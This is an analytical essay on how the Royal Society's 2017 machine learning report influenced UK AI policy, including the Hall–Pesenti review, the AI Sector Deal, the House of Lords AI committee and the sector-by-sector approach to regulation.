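# The Influence of Peter Donnelly's Royal Society Machine Learning Report on UK AI Policy

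## What the 2017 report recommended, and what was already government policy

The Royal Society, the UK's independent academy of science, published the policy report *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example* on 25 April 2017. The statistician Peter Donnelly chaired the working group that wrote it. He was then Professor of Statistical Science at Oxford and director of a genetics institute there, according to the Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics' *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017). Over the next twelve months, the government received an independent review of the AI industry, struck a deal with that industry and announced an advisory body on data ethics, while a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into AI. All four were close to the working group's positions on several points. The report's influence on them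 is harder to establish, because ministers and MPs had begun to act on some of the same points before it appeared.

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer learns to do a task from example data instead of following rules that a programmer has written. A spam filter, for instance, learns which words and senders indicate spam from emails that people have already sorted.

### The working group

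The Society launched the project in November 2015 to find out what machine learning might do over the next five to ten years and what stood in its way. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) lists Donnelly's thirteen colleagues on the project in an appendix. Most were academics, among them the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the lawyer Roger Brownsword and the machine learning researchers Zoubin Ghahramani, Neil Lawrence and Yee-Whye Teh. Demis Hassabis, who founded and ran Google DeepMind, and the investor Hermann Hauser came from business. Three of the academics took jobs in industry while the group was working. Teh took a post at DeepMind in August 2016, Lawrence joined Amazon a month later, and Ghahramani became chief scientist at Uber in March 2017. The group had thus seen the problem among its own members when it asked universities and funders to give "urgent attention" to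 keeping research leaders in academia.

The group held expert workshops and commissioned a study of public attitudes from the polling company Ipsos MORI. Four outside referees read the text before the Society's Council approved it. One referee, the lawyer Genevra Richardson, also co-chaired the Society's parallel study of data governance with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences (Royal Society, January 2017).

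On 24 May 2016, well before the report was published, Nick Jennings, professor of AI at Imperial College London, spoke for the working group at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into robotics and AI. He urged early engagement with the public and proper consent for the use of data (*Oral evidence*, 2016). He also praised the Warnock Commission as a model for handling a controversial technology, though his point was mainly about involving the public early. The commission's work on embryology in the 1980s led to a dedicated regulator, an approach the working group later advised against for machine learning.

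### Data, skills, industry and research

The group accepted that the UK was already a leader in opening up public sector information. It wanted the government to make that information usable by machines as well, with new open standards for things like metadata, which describes what a dataset contains and who made it. For data too sensitive for general release, it proposed agreements that give particular users access under binding legal limits, and it cited UK Biobank, a store of health data for research, as a working example. It also recommended that data from charity-funded and publicly funded research be open by default, and that funders pay for preparing it.

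The group thought schools should teach the key concepts of machine learning within five years and cover its ethics in subjects such as personal, social and health education. Its most concrete proposal for universities concerned masters degrees. It judged that government support for masters courses was likely to be the most effective short-term way to produce informed users who could apply machine learning in their own line of work. It said the government "should consider" a new funded programme, possibly alongside free online courses. Training researchers was a matter for doctoral funding, and the government had already provided for extra PhD places in the Spring 2017 Budget. The group expected 1,000 of these places and asked for machine learning to have priority, with further money if there were more good candidates than places. It also asked that immigration policy, then under revision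 because the UK was leaving the European Union, allow research and innovation to recruit the skills they needed.

The report's industrial recommendations built on the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which ministers had already proposed as a new stream of public money for technologies in which the UK might take a lead. The government had suggested robotics and AI as an early theme. The group welcomed this and asked the fund's managers to treat machine learning as a key technology. It also wanted them to set challenges in fields where few firms yet used machine learning, including manufacturing, law, energy and transport. It recommended that small businesses be able to get advice on the technology from the public bodies that already supported them.

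Finally, the report recommended that research funders support work on problems that affect public trust, though not to the exclusion of other work. These problems were interpretability (finding out why a system reached a particular decision), robustness (making sure it behaves reliably), privacy, fairness, inferring causes from data, human-machine interaction and security. On fairness, the group explained that an algorithm barred from using a person's ethnicity may still discriminate, because address, income and family size can stand in for it. A stricter test would allow only algorithms whose conclusions are demonstrably uncorrelated with ethnicity, but the group said researchers still had to learn how to build them.

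### Governance: nothing for machine learning "per se"

The group called for a new framework to govern data and left its design to the joint study with the British Academy, which became the data governance report of June 2017. But it advised against a similar framework for machine learning itself: "It is not appropriate to set up governance structures for machine learning per se." The group thought the sector concerned should handle questions about a specific use.

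The group used "governance" to mean the legal, ethical, professional and behavioural norms that control how people collect, store, use and transfer data. Under that definition, its advice counted against a general oversight body for machine learning as much as against a general statute.

The two pieces of advice fit together because the group separated the data a system uses from how the system behaves. In its example of mortgage lending, a data governance body might decide whether a lender may use a certain dataset to make lending decisions, and check that the lender meets the relevant standards. The group argued that the body then has no reason to care whether the algorithm uses decision trees or neural networks, two methods of machine learning. It is a separate question whether the system must be able to provide explanations for its decisions, or whether a human must make the final decision,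 and society may well answer it differently in different settings.

The group gave three reasons against an overarching framework. First, machine learning algorithms are computer programs, and it would be odd and intrusive to govern all uses of computer programming. Second, most uses are uncontroversial. A company that uses machine learning to cut its energy use, for example, needs no new rules beyond the general law and proper data handling. Third, the difficult questions depend on context, so transport bodies are best placed to judge how vehicles are tested, medical regulators to judge how medical tools are validated, and financial regulators to judge how algorithms are used in personal finance.

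The case depends mainly on the third argument, the one from context. The first two count against a framework for every use of machine learning, but not against one limited to risky uses. The argument from context counts against that narrower framework too, provided that each sector has a regulator able to do the work. Donnelly's group acknowledged that some sectors might lack suitable mechanisms, that legislators had written the existing laws before anyone conceived of many of the applications, and that some uses might need new frameworks. On liability it listed several options, from strict liability for autonomous vehicles to a rule like the one for dangerous dogs, and chose none. Sector-specific regulation in this form excludes a single regime for the technology but leaves room for a good deal of new regulation.

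### What was in place before April 2017

Six months earlier, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), published on 12 October, MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". By "sector-wide" they meant across AI as a whole, so they were putting off the kind of general regime that Donnelly's group would later advise against. But the MPs' reason, that the field was young, would cease to apply as AI matured, whereas the Royal Society's argument from context would still hold.

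The MPs also recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to establish principles for AI and advise the government on any regulation it needed. The commission would work closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which the government was already setting up on the committee's earlier advice. The committee observed that the ethical and legal issues were "cross-cutting" and would recur as AI spread from field to field, which is a reason to consider them in one place. The Royal Society later disagreed, favouring regulation by sector because Donnelly's group found that the answers would vary between fields. Both observations can be true, and an advisory commission could coexist with sector regulators, but the group did not propose one for machine learning.

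The Commons report is an imperfect baseline because the Society had already contributed to the inquiry, both through written evidence and through Jennings. Some of what looks like earlier, independent policy may therefore partly reflect the same project. The plan to treat data governance separately was also in place by then. On the day the MPs reported, the Royal Society (2016) replied that its joint review with the British Academy was under way.

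Meanwhile, ministers were already treating AI as an industrial opportunity. *Building our Industrial Strategy* (2017), the UK government's green paper (consultation document) of 23 January, listed robotics and AI among the first technologies the Challenge Fund might support. The consultation closed on 17 April, according to the UK government's *Building our Industrial Strategy* (2017) consultation page, eight days before the machine learning report came out.

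The government then used its Digital Strategy of 1 March to commission the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti to review how AI could grow in the UK. Ministers had previewed the Hall–Pesenti review three days earlier in *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*, where they said it "could inform a sector deal", an agreement between government and an industry on what each would do for the other. The review and the idea of a deal both came before the report, so the finished report could have influenced only their contents.

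The UK government's strategy also overlapped with the report in its chapter on digital business, *The digital sectors*. Ministers promised to work with the independent regulators so that regulation "across sectors" would be open to new technology while still protecting the public. The government was therefore already inclined to rely on existing regulators before the Royal Society gave a reasoned defence of that approach. Ministers also said they wanted to keep attracting skilled people from abroad, and confirmed £17.3 million in university grants for robotics and AI.

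The main dates run as follows.

- 12 October 2016: the Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI.
- 16 January 2017: the government replied to the committee, by the date in UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*.
- 23 January 2017: the government published the Industrial Strategy green paper.
- 1 March 2017: the government published the Digital Strategy and commissioned the Hall–Pesenti review.
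- 25 April 2017: the Royal Society published the machine learning report.
- 29 June 2017: the Royal Society and the British Academy published the data governance report, as Research Professional News reported. The House of Lords appointed its AI committee in the same month.
- 15 October 2017: Hall and Pesenti published their review.
- November 2017: the government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) welcomed the same day. The full Industrial Strategy also came out that month.
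- 16 April 2018: the Lords committee reported, by the date in UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).
- Late April 2018: the UK government published the AI Sector Deal, with a foreword that two ministers signed together with Hall and Pesenti.

### Citation, match and causal influence

Dates can rule out influence but cannot establish it, so it helps to distinguish citation, match and causal influence. A citation is a later document naming the machine learning report. A match is a later document making the same recommendation, whether or not it names the report. Neither is enough to show causal influence, which requires that the recommendation would probably not have been made, or not in that form, without the report.

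In April 2017, Donnelly's group suggested that government consider a funded programme of masters courses. In October, Hall and Pesenti also proposed a masters programme, but one that industry would pay for, according to the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). The two proposals match except in who would pay. Three days later, in its *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017), the Royal Society wrote that it had "fed into" the review, and that the result was "consistent with" a number of its own recommendations, including funded masters courses. The first phrase is evidence of contact between the Society and the reviewers. The second means only that their recommendations agreed, and the Society had an interest in pointing that out.

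A citation in the reviewers' own passage on masters courses would be better evidence, since it would show that they had the report in mind when they wrote. But they might still have proposed the courses without it. MPs had complained of skills shortages in robotics and AI a year before, and anyone reviewing the industry in 2017 would have heard the same from employers. Showing that the report influenced the proposal would require more evidence, such as an account from Hall or Pesenti of where the idea came from, or a detail of the proposal that they could hardly have found elsewhere.

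Some matches are much weaker evidence of influence than this one. The Society also listed "continuing to build on the UK's track record of open data" as a point of agreement with the review, but this was advice to carry on with an existing policy, and almost any review of AI would have agreed with it.

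## Skills, data and funding in the Hall–Pesenti review and the AI Sector Deal

The Royal Society published its machine learning report eight weeks after ministers commissioned Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's review, and almost six months before the review came out. Hall and Pesenti cited the report for a technical point about data, but not for skills, where their recommendations are closest to the Royal Society's. When ministers turned the review into the AI Sector Deal the following April, they did not mention the Society.

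### How Hall and Pesenti used the report

In *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, Hall and Pesenti wrote of the Royal Society report that their review "builds on that work and complements it" with concrete actions. This is better evidence of the report's influence than the Society's own statement that it had "fed into" the review, since the reviewers had less reason to exaggerate. But their acknowledgement refers to the report as a whole and doesn't identify which of their actions, if any, came from it.

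The Hall–Pesenti review cites the Royal Society report's third chapter, on extracting value from data, to explain why machine learning systems improve with larger datasets. This point supports the case for sharing data, but it was common knowledge among researchers by 2017, and the reviewers could have taken it from many other sources.

Hall and Pesenti also listed the Royal Society among their contributors, which confirms the contact that the Society described. Hall was a Fellow of the Society, so she could have come across the working group's ideas without reading them in print, and citations would not show that kind of influence.

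The skills chapter, which proposes the masters courses, does not cite the machine learning report. The reviewers relied instead on sources such as the innovation foundation Nesta and the Shadbolt review, a 2016 study of computer science degrees and graduates' job prospects. The general acknowledgement makes some influence on the chapter plausible, but the chapter's references point to a debate about graduate skills that was under way before Donnelly's group reported.

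### The recommendations compared

| Subject | Royal Society, April 2017 | Hall and Pesenti, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Masters courses | Government should consider funding a new programme | Industry should fund 300 places |
| Doctorates | Machine learning should have priority within the 1,000 extra PhD places already expected | At least 200 new places for AI |
| Research leaders | Universities and funders should urgently find ways to recruit and keep them in academia | Turing AI Fellowships |
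| Data | Open public data that machines can use, and controlled access to sensitive data | Data trusts |
| National bodies | No new body for machine learning | An AI Council, and the Alan Turing Institute as national institute for AI |

Donnelly's group wanted people in many lines of work to learn machine learning, including in sectors that hardly used it yet. The company-sponsored masters courses proposed in the Hall–Pesenti review were better suited to supplying the AI industry than to spreading the technology outside it. Companies are more likely to sponsor students they hope to hire, and the firms best able to do so already employ AI specialists.

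The Society's and the review's proposals on data overlap only partly. The Society proposed controlled access mainly for public sector data. The review proposed data trusts, which were repeatable sets of terms under which organisations, including private companies, could share data for AI. Both proposals deal with data too sensitive to publish, but Hall and Pesenti were trying to make it easier for organisations to negotiate with each other, a problem the Society's recommendations barely addressed.

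Hall and Pesenti added the AI Council and the Turing's national role. The council was to be a forum in which industry and academia worked with government to expand the sector, unlike the commission that MPs had wanted at the Turing in 2016. The council was therefore compatible with the Society's advice against governance structures for machine learning.

Robotics was outside the review's scope, as ministers later noted in the Sector Deal. Most wider social questions were also outside it, because the government had asked how to grow an industry. The Royal Society had called for "urgent consideration" of how everyone could share in the benefits of machine learning. It also wanted large research programmes to fund public engagement and postgraduate students in the field to be trained in ethics. Hall and Pesenti drew on the machine learning report mainly for what it said about skills and data.

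### The Society's response

On 18 October 2017, three days after the review appeared, the Royal Society listed five points on which it found the reviewers consistent with its own recommendations:

- digital skills at every level, from school to the workplace
- funded masters courses in machine learning
- more training at PhD level and beyond
- a place for machine learning in the industrial strategy
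- continued work on open data and the safe sharing of data.

The list overstates how closely the two documents agree. Under the first point, the Society included opportunities "not limited by gender, ethnicity or socio-economic background", although its own recommendations in April had mentioned none of these. The phrase "funded Masters courses" leaves out the disagreement about who should fund them. Ministers had put AI into their industrial strategy before either document existed. More doctoral training is the closest match of the five, since both documents called for more researchers, paid for partly with public money.

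In his statement, Donnelly said that machine learning and AI would have a growing impact over the next five to ten years and that there was "much work to be done" to realise and share the benefits. He added that people needed digital skills at every level so that they were prepared for changes at work and businesses of all sizes could use the technology. He did not claim to have influenced the review. Ottoline Leyser, who co-chaired the data governance report, drew a more direct connection, saying she was pleased that the reviewers, who supported the report's proposal for a stewardship body, had "highlighted" it.

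### What ministers promised in the Sector Deal

The government published the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018 (UK government, *AI Sector Deal*, 2018). The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) mentions neither the Royal Society nor the machine learning report. Its notes cite Hall and Pesenti twice and otherwise cite only the accountants PwC, the consultancy Oxford Insights and two commercial sources on the AI market. Ministers said the deal delivered on the review's recommendations, so any influence the Society had on the deal probably came through Hall and Pesenti.

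The AI Sector Deal was worth up to £950 million from government, industry and universities. Up to £603 million of this was newly allocated, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The total did not include a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles.

For schools, ministers pointed to £406 million for maths, digital and technical skills. This included an £84 million computing programme from the Autumn 2017 Budget, which would train up to 8,000 computer science teachers. The aim was for every school to have a suitably qualified GCSE computer science teacher. More computing teachers would make it easier to teach machine learning in schools, as the Society wanted, but the deal did not commit to teaching it.

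The deal's wording on data is closer to the Society's. Donnelly's group had called for a new wave of "open data for machine learning", and ministers now promised to publish more public data in an "open, easily findable and reusable format suitable for machine learning". The similarity may reflect the group's influence, but officials writing about open data and AI in 2018 could naturally have used the phrase anyway. The group had given the government a leading part in creating standards, whereas the deal left AI developers to define them in collaboration with government.

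Government policy also matched the report on industry and immigration. The group had named law as a field where challenge funding could spread machine learning, and ministers offered up to £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance. They also doubled the number of visas for exceptional talent to 2,000 a year, which was in line with both the Society's advice on immigration and their own earlier Digital Strategy.

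### Masters courses and fellowships

Hall and Pesenti proposed 300 masters places, and the deal set an initial cohort of 200 a year, with industry funding and an internship built into the degree. Demand was already high; one university had told the government that it turned away 13 viable candidates for every masters place. In February 2019 ministers announced up to 200 places, with sponsors including DeepMind, Cisco and BAE Systems, according to the education news site FE News. By May 2021 the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) listed 18 sponsors.

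The industry programme started in 2019 and funded scholarships for only three years, according to the UK government's *IMAI Evaluation Report*. The evaluation relied mainly on qualitative feedback from people involved and included lessons for similar schemes.

Meanwhile the government had itself begun to pay for masters-level study. Its 2021 list of achievements includes up to 2,500 places on conversion courses in AI and data science, with up to 1,000 government-funded scholarships. The deal had described such courses as a way for skilled graduates in other disciplines to gain expertise in AI. The courses are close to what Donnelly's group had suggested in 2017, both in who would study and in who would pay, and closer than the masters programme that the Society welcomed that October. But the deal had left industry, universities and government to assess later whether conversion courses were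 needed, and that assessment is a more likely origin for the courses than a three-year-old recommendation.

The Turing AI Fellowships also addressed a slightly different problem from the one the Society had raised. Donnelly's group worried about universities losing their research leaders to companies, while ministers wanted to attract researchers from around the world and keep them in the UK. A professor who left Cambridge for a company laboratory in London would be a loss only on the first view. In practice, a fellowship held at a university serves both aims.

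The deal promised an initial cohort of ten fellows, and the February 2019 package provided for up to five. By 2021 the fellowship scheme had £46 million in funding. It has continued since the deal ended. In October 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, announced 20 new fellows and said their work ranged from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety.

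### From 1,000 PhD places to the doctoral training centres

The PhD places are the easiest commitment to follow in numbers, although the figure of 1,000 does not always refer to the same thing. Donnelly's group had used the figure for the extra places in the 2017 Budget, for which machine learning would have to compete with other subjects.

In the AI Sector Deal, the UK government committed to building towards 200 additional studentships a year in AI and related disciplines by 2020–21, and to supporting at least 1,000 PhD places "at any one time" by 2025. Elsewhere in the deal, ministers said they would fund 450 new PhD places, but did not explain how this fitted the other figures. The government put in £100 million and expected about £60 million from industry.

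The money went to centres for doctoral training, which teach PhD students in yearly cohorts around a common research area. Students take courses and may try short projects before choosing a thesis topic. Physics World's *Dismay as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme* reports that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council began funding such centres in 2009, starting with 59, and evaluated them positively in 2011. The government therefore had a tested way to train AI researchers long before the Society asked it to train more.

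In February 2019 it announced 16 AI centres at 14 universities, for 1,000 students over five years. Times Higher Education reported funding of £100 million from UKRI, £78 million from industrial partners such as Google and Rolls-Royce, and £23 million from the universities. Industry therefore offered more than the deal had anticipated.

But five yearly intakes of 200 students, each studying for four years, give at most 800 students at once, which is short of the 2025 target of 1,000 at any one time. To meet the target, the government would have needed to count AI students it supported in other ways, or those in later centres.

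The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019), a progress report published a year after the deal, said the first 200 students were due to start in 2019. One of the 16 centres, for interactive AI, recruited until 2023 and expects its last cohort to graduate in July 2027, according to the University of Bristol's *About the Centre*. Some students from the original commitment are therefore still working on their doctorates in late 2026.

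By then a second round was under way. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists a further £117 million for new centres, with the first students starting in 2024–25. The terms allowed for 10 to 15 centres, each training five cohorts of students on four-year doctorates. UKRI asked for proposals on the "applications and implications" of AI. The successful bids included an Oxford centre on AI for the environment and a York centre on assuring the safety of autonomous systems.

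There seems to be no published official evaluation of the first 16 centres. UKRI published a report of a July 2022 meeting where the centres' representatives discussed lessons learned and future skills needs, but people who run a programme are not well placed to judge it independently. The available figures show that the government funded the places, but not how many students finished or how many stayed in universities, where Donnelly's group feared a shortage.

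The report probably made little difference to whether AI received doctoral funding, because the money in the 2017 Budget, the training centres and the complaints about skills all came before it. At most, it may have strengthened the case for giving AI a larger share. Hall and Pesenti made that case again six months later and gave a specific figure.

### The AI Council, data trusts and the Turing after 2018

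Ministers had planned the AI Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but in May 2019 they were still promising one by that summer. The entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the council, and Hall became its skills champion. Demis Hassabis, who had sat on Donnelly's working group, became adviser to the Office for AI, the government unit that supported the council and carried out the deal. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap with recommendations for the government's AI strategy.

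The AI Council, which was designed to grow the industry, met for the last time on 21 June 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page. The minutes (AI Council, 2023) record that officials at that meeting set out plans for a more flexible pool of experts to advise on technology in general. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the minister Paul Scully (2023) explained that members' terms of up to three years had ended and that the department wanted more diverse advice. Ministers were by then turning to the risks of the most capable models, and the new group would complement the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had recently set up to work on AI safety and research.

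Data trusts never got beyond pilots under the deal. The government worked on three pilots with the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes access to data. They covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. Hall and Pesenti had conceived of data trusts as repeatable terms for sharing data, but the UK government's 2019 progress report described a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data".

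The pilots found "huge demand" for data trusts and similar arrangements, and identified possible benefits such as lower costs and fairer control over who uses data. However, they covered only the first stages, scoping and design, so they could not show whether a working trust would persuade organisations to share more data. Two years later, the UK government's list of achievements still contained only these three pilots. Ministers have since withdrawn the Sector Deal and now refer readers to the June 2025 Modern Industrial Strategy.

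In the AI Sector Deal, ministers backed the Alan Turing Institute's expansion into the national academic institute for AI and data science, a role it has kept, and listed £42 million of research council funding for it. Eight more universities had recently joined the five that founded it. The institute later wrote guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to help organisations explain decisions made with AI. Donnelly's group had wanted more research on this problem.

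Times Higher Education reported on 30 November 2026 that an academic review had found the Alan Turing Institute on the right trajectory after a turbulent period (*Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*).

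## The House of Lords committee and sector-by-sector regulation

Ten days before ministers published the AI Sector Deal, which did not mention the Royal Society, a House of Lords committee listed the machine learning report among the work it meant to build on. The committee agreed with Donnelly's group that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields, and governments of both main parties have since kept to that policy. But many others had given the committee the same advice, and it cited them rather than the Society when it explained its view of regulation.

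### How the report entered the inquiry

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, with the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones as chair. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in person between October and December, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018).

In the opening chapter of its report, the committee listed five reports that it had "sought to build upon": the machine learning report, the 2016 Commons report, the data governance report, the Hall–Pesenti review and the government's Industrial Strategy. The committee summarised the Royal Society's recommendations on open data standards, education, immigration, industrial strategy and public dialogue, and ended with the Society's preference for "specific sectoral approaches to regulating AI".

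The summary differs from the original in two ways. Donnelly's group had written about machine learning, whereas the committee had chosen to discuss AI as a whole, partly because machine learning might not always be the most successful branch of AI. This makes little difference here, since none of the group's three reasons depends on a system learning from data. The committee also left out the group's warning that some sectors might have no suitable regulator. This matters more, because anyone who read only the summary would think the Society had more faith in the existing regulators than it did.

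The Society also sent the committee written evidence. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had asked in its *Artificial intelligence call for evidence* (2017) whether AI should be regulated and, if so, how. But the passage that members quoted from the Society's submission is about how the public judges a use of machine learning by who is behind it, who benefits and whether a human takes part in the decision. That passage is almost identical to one in the machine learning report, so the committee was in effect quoting Donnelly's group.

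### The survey of public attitudes

The committee also used the survey that the Society had commissioned from Ipsos MORI, reported in *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017). Interviewers spoke to 978 people face to face in their homes between 22 January and 8 February 2016, and Ipsos MORI weighted the answers to represent the UK population. It then held two weekend-long discussion events, in Birmingham and London, and evening focus groups in Oxford and Huddersfield.

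Members quoted the survey's findings that 76% of respondents had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions, and that 89% knew of at least one of eight applications of machine learning. They also quoted the findings that only 9% had heard the term "machine learning" and 3% said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about it.

The sample's margin of error is roughly three percentage points at most, far too small to explain the gap between 89% and 9%. The committee's interpretation of the gap is less certain. It took the 9% as a sign that few people knew how the applications worked, but someone who has never heard the term may still understand roughly why an online shop recommends certain products. The committee itself noted that the public was far more familiar with the term "artificial intelligence". The 3% figure is more relevant, although it measures only how much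 people thought they knew. The interviews were also two years old by the time the committee reported.

In the discussion events, people's views depended heavily on the application. They saw the greatest promise in health, for instance, but worried that machines in social care would replace human contact. This gives some support to the group's argument from context, because any regulator would have to consider such differences, but it does not show that each field needs its own regulator. Ipsos MORI reported that participants generally found it hard to discuss regulation at all.

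### Schools, liability and opaque systems

Several of the committee's other recommendations match the Society's. Both wanted schools to teach the ethics of the technology, and wanted immigration rules that would let skilled people in. Donnelly's group had left the question of liability open, and the committee asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to clarify the legal position. These were common concerns in 2017, and none of the matches is distinctive enough to trace to the Society.

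The committee went further than the Royal Society on systems whose workings are hard to understand. The Royal Society had described a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than doctors expected. Such patients did survive more often, but only because they received more intensive treatment. A hospital that followed the model without examining it might have treated them less intensively. The Society nevertheless pointed out that more interpretable methods are often less accurate, and thought the right balance would vary with the use. The committee warned that if companies did not make their systems more intelligible, regulators might have to prohibit opaque technology in "significant and sensitive areas of life and society".

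### What witnesses said about regulation

The committee sorted its witnesses into three groups by their views on regulation: those who thought existing law was enough, those who wanted a cautious, staged approach, and those who wanted immediate action.

TechUK, a trade body for more than 950 companies, belonged to the first group. It said that worries about AI were mainly about the use of data, which data protection law already covered. Robert Fisher and six fellow professors and researchers argued more broadly that most AI is part of products and systems already subject to regulation and liability law.

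The law firm Kemp Little, one of the more cautious witnesses, warned that detailed legislation can be almost out of date by the time Parliament passes it because technology moves so fast. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, wanted the government to encourage ethical frameworks first, to support industry self-regulation.

The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action because nobody could guarantee that algorithms were unbiased. The law firm Bristows argued that regulation could help companies by making the public more willing to trust AI, as it had with aviation. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation must hold an industry back. But the committee complained that few witnesses said clearly which specific regulations it should consider.

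The Royal Society favoured existing regulators but did not insist on waiting before making new rules for particular uses, so it did not fit neatly into any of these camps.

Members also heard arguments the group had not made against a general AI law. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at Surrey, said that if the law covered only "AI" software, some companies would stop using the label. Others disagreed about whether AI needed its own regulator. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted an independent body to examine algorithms, while Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, thought a new regulator might overlap with many existing ones.

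The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." It thought existing regulators were "best placed" to consider how any later regulation would affect their sectors. It asked the Office for AI and the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps in existing regulation. Because the extra work could be substantial, it also wanted the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to advise on whether regulators had enough resources.

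### How far the report shaped the conclusion

The committee summarised the machine learning report and singled out its advice on regulation, so some influence is plausible. Yet in its whole passage on regulation, including its conclusion, the committee cited more than twenty witnesses without citing the Royal Society or its written evidence.

The committee did not need to rely on the Royal Society group for this argument, because other witnesses made it too. Chris Reed, a law professor, told the committee it was "inappropriate and impossible" to design one regime for all AIs. Olivier Thereaux said AI would spread across many sectors, many of which already had regulators, which is close to the group's argument about context. The government, whose Digital Strategy already relied on existing regulators, told the committee that all sector regulators should be involved in adapting to AI.

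The words "at this stage" also suggest an influence other than the Society, because they make the Lords' conclusion depend on timing. The Commons committee's conclusion in 2016 had also depended on timing, but the Society's had not. The Lords combined the two positions by rejecting a general law for the time being and relying on sector regulators for whatever came next.

The Lords would probably have reached the same conclusion without the machine learning report, even allowing for the Society's part in the Commons inquiry, which included a letter from Donnelly (Royal Society, *Consultation response*, 2016). At most, the report gave that conclusion extra authority, because the Society had less to gain from light regulation than the trade bodies and companies asking for it.

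The Lords also proposed a voluntary code for AI in every sector, which the Society had not done. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists the code's five principles, which include intelligibility and fairness, the protection of privacy, and a ban on giving AI autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. The committee thought the code could later become the basis for regulation.

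### From the Lords report to the 2023 white paper

The government published its response, *AI in the UK* (2018), on 28 June. When peers debated the report that November, Clement-Jones praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018).

Two years later, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* inquiry planned a single evidence session on what had become of the recommendations, and in December 2020 the committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) records that peers did not debate it until 25 May 2022. By then the government was addressing coordination problems through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority work together. In the debate, the minister called the forum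 an important step but said the government still had to consider "whether further measures are needed".

Ministers gave a fuller answer in their March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Existing regulators would apply five common principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to challenge decisions, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). This approach is closer to the Lords' design, with its code for every sector, than to the Society's.

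It is unclear whether the 2018 response, the 2020 follow-up or the white paper cites the machine learning report. A citation would add little evidence of influence, because by 2023 ministers could have taken the policy from the Lords committee, the evidence it had collected, or their own 2017 Digital Strategy.

The government confirmed the approach in February 2024 in its response to the white paper consultation. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024), the government said it would "not rush to legislate" and would leave existing regulators to address risks "in a targeted way", but it did not rule out targeted binding rules.

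### Gaps between regulators and general-purpose models

The first argument against this policy is that some uses of AI have no obvious regulator, a problem that Donnelly's group had acknowledged but the Lords' summary had left out. One example, from the Society's report, is an algorithm that screens job applications and learns to prefer men because the people who sorted the earlier applications did. Recruitment has no regulator comparable to those for medicines or banking, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on general equality and data protection law.

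Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing law regulates AI only incidentally and not well, and that the gaps are large. The institute's *Regulate to innovate* (2021) had already proposed that a central body oversee statutory rules for AI in every field, and that each regulator write a code of practice for its own sector. The institute accepted that context matters but rejected it as a reason to do without common rules.

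General-purpose models are harder to regulate by sector because one company trains the model and many others build it into products for very different uses. A financial regulator can tell a bank how to use such a model, but is much less well placed to govern how the developer trained and tested it. If the same fault appears in a bank, a hospital and a school, three regulators may each have to discover it. The argument from context relies on systems being built for particular contexts, and many of the most important systems no longer are.

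Many of the safety obligations on developers of these models have been voluntary. Computer Weekly reported that, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess their models' risks throughout development and use and to set limits on the risks they would accept. The government's AI Security Institute studies advanced models, but a peer pointed out in July 2026 that it has no power to compel companies to cooperate.

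Defenders of the policy reply that the gaps are smaller than they look, because much existing law applies in every sector. Lord Vallance, then a science minister, listed data protection, competition and equality law in a written answer of 23 June 2025, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute had argued that the real choice in the white paper was between existing regulators and a new one, not between sector-specific and cross-sector regulation. The Information Commissioner, whom the Lords had expected to play a "pivotal" part, already works across the economy.

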